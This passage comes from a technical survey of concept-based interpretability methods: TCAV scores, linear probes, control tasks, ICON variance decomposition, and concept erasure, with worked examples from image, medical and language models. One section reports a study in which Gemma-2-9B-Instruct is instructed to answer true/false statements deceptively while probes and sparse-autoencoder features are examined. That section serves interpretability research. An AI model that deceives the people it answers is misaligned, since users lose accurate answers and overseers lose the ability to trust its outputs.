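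If the representation contains no information about the concept, the right-hand side is zero. The prediction is then independent of the label, and a valid global test rejects with probability at most α. The same argument works for the conditional test if every quantity is conditioned on the other labels.

A concept score has no such protection, because H determines Z_j completely and the inequality therefore places no useful limit on how much information Z_j and Ŷ can share. The inequality does limit how much information Z_j can share with the real concept, C. If H contains no information about C, neither does any score computed from H, regardless of the vector.

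Teneggi and Sulam used human labels for the attributes of birds in photographs, and they warn that general-purpose vision-language models may lack the expertise these attributes require. Where no labels exist, they suggest having a language model answer questions such as "Does this bird have an orange bill?" for each image. The inequality would also apply to these answers, since they come from outside the model under test, but any wrong answer would mislabel the image.

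Even with labels, a test can detect a proxy instead of the concept. Suppose half of all lesions have changed recently, half have a crusty surface, and the two properties agree in 80% of lesions. If a model encodes crust and nothing else related to change, its representations share 0.28 bits of information with the label "evolving", out of a possible 1 bit. A prediction that depends on crust can also share up to 0.28 bits with that label, and a test with enough samples will then reject independence between the two. Adding "crusty surface" to the concept list fixes this for the conditional test, but only if the user thinks of it and the label captures what the model encodes.

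### Reading the result

The table lists what each result can mean, depending on the concept's status in the model. Any rejection can also be a false one.

| Status of the concept | Test on a concept score rejects | Test on a human label rejects | Test does not reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | The vector represents the concept, or something correlated with it | The prediction depends on the concept, as the user supposes | There are too few images, the kernel is unsuitable, or the dependence cancels out over the population |
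| Encoded but not used | The score is correlated with something the head uses | The concept tends to occur with something the head uses | The concept has little or no relation to the prediction in these images |
| Not encoded | The vector represents something else | The representation encodes a proxy | The score happens to be unrelated to the prediction, or the label has no strong proxy |

Both test results are possible in every row, so the result alone doesn't establish which row applies. In the first row, dependence can cancel out. For example, changing the representation along the vector (1, 1) changes the prediction, yet the vector's score is independent of the prediction. In the second row, the conditional test can remove some of the misleading rejections, but only if the list includes the property that the head uses.

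The word "absent" adds to the confusion, because a concept can be absent from an image, a class or the feature space. Stripes are absent from a photograph of a brown horse, so the photograph gets a low score if the vector represents stripes. The animal labels in Teneggi and Sulam's experiment describe whole species, so an attribute marked as absent from a class could still appear in a particular photograph. A concept is absent from the feature space when the encoder doesn't represent it. A low score doesn't indicate this, because a vector that represents nothing in particular still gives some images high scores and others low ones.

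### Concept vectors that represent something else

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced a misleading vector under controlled conditions. They generated images of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". In one version of the data, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and TCAV correctly gave high scores only to "stripes" and "triangle". In another version, only triangles could be red, and TCAV gave "red" a high score as well.

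The network probably wasn't using red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. But the vector for "red" was similar to the vector for "triangle", because red images always contained triangles. The network encoded the colour in this case, so "red" belongs in the second row of the table. Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for colours that exclude each other tend to point in opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also stands for "not blue" and "not green".

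In a second experiment, the researchers trained probes on a melanoma classifier to separate images with one of 12 expert-labelled clinical concepts from random images. The probes were right only 50–65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Replacing the random images with ones in which experts had marked the concept as absent raised the accuracy to 60–75%. Accuracy was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which the researchers suspect are easier to represent. Even a probe with 50% accuracy produces a concept vector, so a user who looked only at the importance scores wouldn't notice how inaccurate the probe was.

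The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In the shape experiments, probes recognised "cross" with over 93% accuracy at every layer examined, yet TCAV indicated that the concept had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the shape data, and 14% in a network trained on photographs, the influence at a quarter or more of the layers had the opposite direction from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so each layer's score measures something slightly different.

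### How stable the vectors are

Concept vectors also change with the images used to train the probe. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when trained on different image collections. Wenkmann and Garreau examine a narrower source of variation, the random images contrasted with the concept images. One draw of random images might give a TCAV score of 0.7 and another a neutral 0.5.

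Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models agreed with this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this mainly to borderline images, for which a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of the sensitivity. If the scores from s independent runs are averaged, the variance of the average does fall in proportion to 1/s. They therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random images in each to get a stable TCAV score.

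A test can give stable results even when the vector does not represent the intended concept. If all the concept images for red show triangles, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the effect of a vector that mixes red with triangles.

The same distinction limits TCAV's check against random images. The check catches vectors that point in unrelated directions from run to run, but not a vector that consistently represents the wrong property. "Red" passed because its images had triangles in common, and triangles mattered to the class. The check also doesn't help with a vector from a text encoder, because the encoder produces the same vector every time the user types the word.

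### Dividing up a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) argues that methods such as probes and TCAV go wrong because they examine one concept at a time. Its alternative, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), measures how much of the variation in a layer's representations each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the outcome (the quantity the model predicts, such as the diagnosis). It requires a trained model and a set of images labelled for every concept and the outcome.

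1. ICON finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of the layer's entries that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and searches the remainder for another pair. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the concepts and the layer.
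3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their squared weights and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept receives only the variance that the concepts ahead of it haven't already explained.
4. It adds up each concept's variance over all pairs and divides by the total variance of the layer.

The outcome counts as one of the variables throughout. The shares of all the variables and an unexplained share, σ², add up to 1, so the user can compare layers of different sizes.

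The ranking determines which concept is credited with the variance that correlated concepts share. Suppose "microscope" alone explains 40% of a combination's variance, "melanoma" alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 45%. If "microscope" has the larger weight, it is credited with 40% and "melanoma" with 5%. In the reverse order, "melanoma" would be credited with 30% and "microscope" with 15%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no unique division exists. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, although it understates weaker concepts that the model does encode.

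#### A simulation with known answers

The researchers first tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes, for which they had written the causal rules. Of 100 concepts, 13 affected only the image and two affected both the image and the outcome. The other 85 had no effect on the image, so the network couldn't encode them. Sixty of these were correlated with one of the 15 concepts that affected the image, three affected only the outcome, and 22 were unrelated to everything else.

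The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 of the concepts and 500 images. They measured error as the distance between a method's shares and the true ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). Two layers before the output, ICON's median error was 0.34, while the best of seven other methods had an error of 0.52. One layer before the output, ICON's was 0.22 and the best other method's was 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

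ICON's main advantage was with the irrelevant concepts. As their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned grew by a factor of at most 1.2. Part of the overall gap in error arises because probe and TCAV scores aren't shares of variance, as Rane and colleagues point out. The 15 relevant concepts were independent of one another, so the simulation didn't test the difficult case in which the network encodes two correlated concepts and ICON has to divide variance between them.

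#### An artefact the model never saw

The skin-lesion experiment comes closest to testing a concept that the model doesn't encode. Rane and colleagues removed the 795 images that showed the edge of a microscope lens from a public collection of 25,331. They trained a network on the remaining training images, so it never saw this artefact during training. Then they inserted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma test images and examined the network with nine versions of the test set, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

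In the last two layers, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the total importance of nine artefacts and nine diagnoses in all nine versions. The linear probe assigned it a share that rose with the correlation, up to 12%. Scores from two variants of TCAV stayed high and varied without a clear pattern. The network encodes signs of melanoma, so if nearly every melanoma image in the test set has a lens, a linear probe can predict the lens from those signs. The lens labels come from outside the model, and the lens looks important to the probe because the signs of melanoma act as a proxy for it.

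A second test measured scores for a timestamp that appeared in no training image, using a network that had learned to associate the lens with melanoma. The probe's score for the timestamp rose as more of the lens images contained it, while ICON's score stayed below 1%. The score from one version of TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets, although the network was the same.

A method that always reported low importance would pass both tests, so Rane and colleagues also trained nine networks on data in which 10% to 90% of melanoma images contained the lens. The importance ICON reported for the lens at the output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the most affected one. The networks' reliance on the lens also rose. Accuracy was higher on test images with the lens than on clean ones, by 0.2 percentage points for the least affected of the nine and by 7 points for the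 most affected.

A network can encode a concept at one layer and not at a later one, so testing a single layer shows only whether that layer encodes it. ICON found the lens in the early layers of the clean network too, because the lens was visible in the images and these layers respond to visible shapes. The clean network had filtered it out from the fourth layer before the output onwards, whereas a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images kept a large share of it up to the output.

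Rane and colleagues didn't measure the true importance of the lens in the clean network. They treated it as zero because the network had no chance to learn the association. This assumption is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still disturb a network's later layers. The design also suits ICON's rule for shared variance, since the lens correlated less strongly than melanoma with what the network encoded.

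#### Brain scans

For two brain-scan models, nobody knew the correct answer in advance. One was 60% accurate at distinguishing binge drinkers from people who never binge. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a probe also identified the outcome and several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing, which supports ICON's result.

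The other model estimated age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age and under 1% to the other concepts combined. The probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time next after age. To decide between the two rankings, Rane and colleagues used Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure to test whether the prediction depended on each of eight concepts, given age and the other seven. The prediction depended on the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age. It showed no dependence on sex or employment status. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0065, against a limit of 0.00625), so those three concepts are less sharply separated from the rest than the pass-or-fail result suggests. ICON attributed only 0.4% of the variance to the date of the scan, so a prediction can depend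 on a concept that accounts for very little of its variance.

#### The unexplained share

ICON's most useful addition for a user who doubts their concept list may be σ², the share of variance that the concepts leave unexplained. In the skin-lesion networks, the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. At the output, they left about 55% unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images. In the age model, about 22% of the output's variance was unexplained.

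The unexplained share may be large because the layer encodes concepts that aren't on the list, or because it encodes listed concepts in a non-linear form that ICON can't detect. Rane and colleagues can't yet distinguish between these causes, and the share doesn't show what a missing concept might be.

The figure of less than 1% for the lens is a share of only the importance that ICON assigned, which in the hidden layers covers at most a fifth of the variance. Any non-linear trace of the lens would fall into the other four fifths. The result is good evidence that the lens had no large linear role in the last two layers, but it doesn't prove that those layers contained no information about it.

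## How can one check that a concept is represented and that the model uses it?

Whether a non-linear trace of the microscope lens, which ICON would miss, counts as "representing" the lens depends on the meaning of the word. Researchers use it for at least four properties, listed here from weak to strong:

- A concept is recoverable if some function, however complicated, can predict its labels from the representation better than chance.
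- It is decodable if a simple probe can do so.
- It is specific if a probe can predict the concept itself and not only things that tend to accompany it.
- It is used if altering the encoded information changes the model's output.

The order isn't strict, since a model can use a concept in a form that a simple probe misses.

### Recoverable concepts

A concept C is recoverable from a representation H when their mutual information, I(C; H), is above zero, which is an easy condition to meet. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A photograph's pixels therefore represent stripes, spiculation and every other visible property in this sense. An encoder cannot add information about a concept that is not in its input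 (the data-processing inequality), so by this measure no layer represents a visible concept better than the raw image does.

A powerful probe's success therefore reveals little about the encoder. Failure would reveal more, but nobody can try every function, and a probe may fail because it had too few training images. The clearest cases of a concept not being represented come from reasoning about the input. For example, a single photograph can't show whether a lesion is evolving. A useful precaution is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

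### Limiting the power of the probe

Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed usable information, which measures how much a representation helps predictors of a limited kind. The user first chooses a family V of predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor gives a probability for the label, and its log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit and a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits. Usable information is then

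I_V(H → C) = L_V(C) − L_V(C | H).

L_V(C) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach on the concept C without the representation H, and L_V(C | H) is the lowest they can reach with it. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose a representation has two entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is present exactly when the two entries agree. The entries determine the concept, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But each entry alone is unrelated to the concept, and no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing, so a linear probe can use none of this information. If the next layer multiplies the two entries, the product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 otherwise, and a linear probe on that layer can use the full bit.

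Later layers can increase usable information, although they can't increase mutual information. This fits Kim and colleagues' observation that linear classifiers recognised objects more accurately at later layers of an image network.

V should match the intended use. Linear probes are the natural choice for tests on concept scores, because a concept score is itself a weighted sum of the representation's entries. Like a linear probe, a linear head can't multiply the two entries in the example.

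Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) look for a region of feature space, which can have a curved boundary, rather than assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction. In the example, the concept occupies two opposite corners of a square, so a curve can separate it from the other two corners but a straight line cannot. This requires a more flexible probe, which can also fit more patterns unrelated to the concept. A region also provides no single vector c for the score ⟨c, h⟩, although a user could run the global test on the classifier's output instead.

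### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because the encoder has organised its representations by the concept, or because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to distinguish these two cases. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

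Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. The table compares this with the selectivity of a small neural network used as a probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

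The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. Its slight advantage on the real task could come entirely from memorising, so it is poor evidence that the model encodes grammar non-linearly. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units made it much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

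Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

#### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

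*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, was misleading. Its probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. A representation that identifies the word supplies most of what the control task requires.

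*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A complicated probe therefore adds bits even if it is accurate, and the user doesn't have to tune the probe's size to get a meaningful result.

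#### Controls for images

Control tasks need inputs that recur, as words do. Photographs rarely recur, so random labels on individual photographs would not carry over to the test set. A user can instead give the same random label to all images that share a property. For bird attributes, that property could be species. If a probe for "orange bill" does no better than a probe for these random labels, it may only be identifying the species and applying a memorised label for it.

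A control works best when it targets a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label, which only a probe that detected position could predict. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

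Shuffling all the labels gives a simpler baseline of what chance alone would produce. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applies this baseline to single neurons in a model for tabular data. It uses emergency-department records, with diagnostic codes as concepts, and measures the mutual information between each neuron and each code. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly tied to a particular code. The model may still represent the other concepts, since information can be spread over many neurons. A probe can detect such information because it combines all the neurons.

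### Separating a concept from its companions

A probe can decode a concept even when the model encodes only a correlated one. In the earlier example, "evolving" and "crusty surface" agree in 80% of lesions, so a probe can predict "evolving" from an encoding of crust alone. Neither a shuffled baseline nor a control task detects this, because crust is a real property of the lesion that does predict the label.

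Conditional probing measures how much information a representation adds about a concept beyond a control variable, here the crust label. The user trains one probe on the crust label alone and another on the crust label together with the representation. The difference between their log losses is the usable information that the representation adds. The crust label alone reduces the loss for "evolving" from 1 bit to 0.72. If the encoder represents crust and nothing else about change, adding the representation leaves the loss at 0.72. If the loss falls to 0.60, the representation contributes 0.12 bits beyond crust.

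Errors in the control variable can produce a false gain. Suppose the person labelling crust is wrong for one lesion in ten, while the encoder captures crust perfectly. The faulty label reduces the loss only to 0.83 bits, and the representation reduces it to 0.72. This gain of about 0.10 bits looks much like the genuine one, although the representation contains no information about change beyond what crust provides. Conditional probing also controls only for correlated concepts that the user has labelled.

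#### Vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far companions alone can take a probe. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each object, they did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on further images without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly accepted.
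3. They trained a second probe to separate those 50 false positives from ordinary negatives. It never received an image of the object during training.
4. They tested both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes trained without the object were right 74% of the time. The two concept vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

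Part of that similarity comes from the experiment's design, because the second probe learns from images that the first one selected. Some of the shared features may also belong to the animals rather than the scenery, since an animal that a probe mistakes for a horse may have legs like a horse's. Still, the 74% shows that a probe can reach a respectable accuracy without learning the object itself.

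To test the effect of the background specifically, the researchers also cut each object out of its test image and placed it on a random background. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The artificial look of the pasted images may explain some of this drop, but generated images and heatmaps also suggested that the probes relied on the background. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the top corners of the image, perhaps because they showed sky.

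Training the vector to match an outline of the object reduced the dependence on background. These vectors were less accurate on ordinary images (63%), but were still 59% accurate on random backgrounds. Also giving each feature the same weight everywhere in the image raised these accuracies to 73% and 61%. The method needs outlines, so it suits objects such as "car" better than attributes such as "irregular" or "blue-whitish".

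Moving representations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. But this difference disappeared at several late layers. Probe accuracy tends to be highest late in the network, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues advise against using it to choose a layer.

Their experiments also show why a probe's accuracy on its training images is not evidence that a concept is represented. With 100 images and a representation of thousands of numbers, a flat boundary can fit almost any assignment of labels, including a random one. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly.

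#### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why even perfect accuracy can't establish what a score measures. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. The score s₁ = T is 1 for reviews that praise the service and 0 for those that criticise it. The score s₂ = T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for the first group and 0 or 0.5 for the second. Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when the review is edited to criticise the food instead of praising it.

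Klein then measured this effect in two language models, with 70 standard probes for each setting. The training data was set up so that the concept and an irrelevant attribute agreed in 90% of texts. People or a language model edited test texts to change only the irrelevant attribute, and two further checks by language models removed edits that changed anything else. The table gives the change in the concept score as a share of the gap between the two classes. It includes only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

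| Concept | Edited attribute | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Changing a review's opinion of the food moved the score of one of the most accurate "service" probes 83% of the way to the other class. Accuracy did not reliably predict this sensitivity, as the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

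The training data were the main cause. In ordinary product reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to sentiment, but the probes learned it when the two were correlated in the training sample. When Klein trained the probes on data without this correlation, the average shift fell to at most 0.08 for biographies and product reviews. For restaurant reviews it remained as high as 0.28 on Qwen, where the directions for service and food were similar.

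This suggests balancing the training images or texts so that the concept appears equally often with and without its usual companion. If that isn't possible, the user can choose among probes by their accuracy on conflict cases, where the concept and its companion disagree. For service on Qwen, choosing probes this way lowered the shift from 0.69 to 0.54. Adding probes from which Klein had removed the food direction to the candidates lowered it to 0.34, and AUROC fell by only 0.007.

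The edits were imperfect, since the language models that checked them often disagreed and human labels existed only for the restaurant reviews. A probe that passes may still be sensitive to attributes that nobody tested.

### Vectors from a text encoder

Training a probe gives the user at least some check on whether a concept is represented. If the representations don't vary with the concept, the probe's accuracy on new images stays near chance. A vector from a text encoder doesn't provide this check, because the encoder produces an embedding for any phrase, whether or not the image representations vary with the property the phrase names.

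The user can test whether a text vector is related to its concept by using the vector as a probe and measuring its AUROC on labelled images. This needs few labels because there is nothing to train. With 50 images that have the concept and 50 that don't, a vector unrelated to the concept has an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of cases, so a value of 0.75 would be clear evidence of some relationship.

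If the phrase fails, comparing its result with that of a linear probe trained on other images from the same source helps to find the cause. If the probe succeeds, the encoder holds usable information that the phrase doesn't capture, and the user can try another phrase or use the probe's vector. If the probe also fails, the concept may be absent, non-linear or too rare in the training images.

Text vectors can also encode things that often occur with the concept, because captions mention them together. The embedding of "stripes" may lie close to images of zebras for reasons other than their stripes, such as the savannah in the background. A fair test therefore includes striped shirts and awnings as positive images, and plain horses on the savannah as negative ones. A high AUROC on zebras and random photographs would not show whether the vector detects stripes or something that occurs with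 them.

### Testing use by erasing the concept

Even a specific vector doesn't show that the model uses the concept. One can test this directly by removing the concept from the representation, running the rest of the model and comparing the output with the original. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Elazar's team found that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the model relies on it for its task.

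Erasing a concept by setting every representation's component along the probe's vector to zero often leaves part of the concept behind. Suppose the concept raises both entries of a two-dimensional representation by 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 in the first entry and 4 in the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the less noisy entry, with weights (1, 0.25), and is right 71% of the time. After the user removes the component along that vector, a new probe is still right 57% of the time. If the model's output stays the same after the removal, the remaining information could be the reason.

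LEACE, a method from 2023, avoids this by making the average representation the same for every value of the label, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) notes that LEACE also changes the representations as little as possible. But LEACE doesn't remove non-linear traces. In the example where a concept is present when two entries agree, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing.

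Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared such methods by what they capture and what they leave behind. They describe a concept by a subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of a few vectors, and train probes on the parts of the representation inside and outside it. This gives four measures:

- Retention is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the concept from inside the subspace.
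- Leakage is the accuracy with which a probe predicts it from outside.
- Purity is the error rate for a different concept inside the subspace, so a high value is good.
- Interference is the error rate for that different concept outside the subspace, which shows how much erasure damages it.

They applied the measures to gender in short biographies, using representations from the language model BERT. The subspaces found by an ordinary probe and by LEACE both retained as much information about gender as the whole representation. But a new probe could still predict gender well from what lay outside the ordinary probe's subspace, whereas it did little better than guessing the more common gender when given only what lay outside LEACE's.

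The representation therefore held gender redundantly, in two different subspaces that each contained all the linearly decodable information about it. Any method that uses a single concept vector may pick one that represents gender accurately but that the head does not depend on. Conclusions about that vector's angle to another vector, or about the effect of moving along it, may not hold for an equally good alternative.

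LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to compute the erasure. When Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to find the subspace, train the probes and test them, LEACE left some information behind in HuBERT, a speech model. None of the methods they compared confined speaker identity to a small subspace when tested on new speakers, though several confined the identity of the speech sound. A user should therefore check on new images whether a newly trained probe can still decode the erased concept.

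### Which parts of a probe affect the output

Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that was both accurate and relevant to the model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer for 18% of statements.

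To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each a learned direction. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's vector, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed different sets of features. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown. Removing the features high only in the probe's ranking shifted the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones (a relative shift of 0.24 against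 0.05).

Shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output, so we would expect them to change more answers. That choice doesn't explain the whole difference, because the features with the greatest estimated influence, chosen without regard to the probe, changed only 5% of answers. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random ones 1.0%.

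The direction of the change also matters. In a test with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". This pushed the model towards "False" without making it more truthful, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention shows that these features affect the answer, but not that they hold the model's belief about the statement. The study also covers only one main model, layer and task.

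Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a similar separation during training. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 saved versions of each of two small language models. At each stage they measured selectivity and, relative to a control task, how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes within the concept's subspace. For several concepts, decodability rose to a plateau, while sensitivity peaked and then declined. A concept can therefore remain easy to decode after the model's predictions have become less sensitive to the directions that encode it. The sensitivity measure relies on gradients, which describe the effects of very small changes, so it can't replace an erasure experiment.

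### What erasure can damage

A change in the output after erasing a concept doesn't prove that the model used it, because erasure can also remove correlated concepts. Suppose a model encodes only whether a lesion is malignant, as 1 or −1, and half of the lesions are malignant. Dermatologists label half of the lesions as having an irregular border, and this label agrees with malignancy in 80% of cases. The average representation is then 0.6 for irregular borders and −0.6 for regular ones. An erasure method that makes these averages equal has to set the only informative entry to zero, so the model can no longer diagnose malignancy. The user would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the border, which it never encoded.

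The interference measure would reveal the problem, since the error rate for malignancy would rise to 50%. But the measure can't always distinguish damage caused by the erasure from a legitimate connection between concepts. If a model computes malignancy from the border, erasing the border should make it worse at recognising malignancy at later layers. The informative comparison is therefore between probes for co-occurring concepts before and after the erasure, at the layer where it takes place.

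Erasure can also produce representations that no image would, and the rest of the network may respond to them unpredictably. Removing random directions shows how much of the effect any similar disturbance would cause. The two removals should change the representation by similar amounts, which removing the same number of directions doesn't guarantee. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the representation's length and the 16 shared features only 5.7%, yet removing the shared ones changed more answers, so size can't explain their greater effect.

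If erasing a concept doesn't change the output, the model may not use the concept, or the erasure may have missed a non-linear or redundant copy. In a language model, later layers may also retrieve the information from other words in the text. An unchanged output is convincing evidence that the model doesn't use the concept only if new probes, including a non-linear one, can't decode the concept after the erasure.

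### An order for the checks

A user who wants to test the importance of a concept can combine these methods as follows, starting with the cheapest.

1. Collect labels for the concept, made without the model, and for its most likely companions. Set aside the images for the importance test, because its guarantee assumes a score that the user fixed without seeing them.
2. Measure the concept vector's AUROC on labelled images that played no part in creating it, and compare the result with shuffled labels. If the vector fails, try a linear probe and then a slightly more flexible one. If everything fails, report that the concept couldn't be tested at this layer, not that it was unimportant.
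3. Train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network and on control labels built around the likeliest shortcut, such as the species or the hospital. A similar accuracy there means that the original result says little about the concept.
4. Repeat the measurement on conflict cases, such as striped objects that aren't animals, and use conditional probing to check that the representation adds something to the companions' labels. Where possible, edit only the companion and see whether the score moves. If it does, rebalance the training images and fit a new vector.
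5. If the conclusion will be about use, erase the concept and measure the change in the output. Compare it with the effect of random directions of similar size, and check with new probes that the concept is gone and its companions are intact.
6. Fix the vector and run the importance test on the images set aside at the start.

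## Which human concepts do trained models represent?

Researchers have looked for human concepts in models trained on photographs, images of skin lesions, chess positions and text. Most of these studies test whether a concept can be decoded from the model, and fewer test whether the model uses it.

### Objects, scenes and birds

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" assumes that the network detects the bed and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that this assumption can't be right if beds are harder for a network to learn than bedrooms.

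Linear probes trained on representations from ResNet18, an image classifier, had a median score of 7.6% for labelled concepts such as objects, parts and colours. The median was 37.5% for the 365 kinds of scene that such concepts are meant to explain. For the CUB bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the 200 species.

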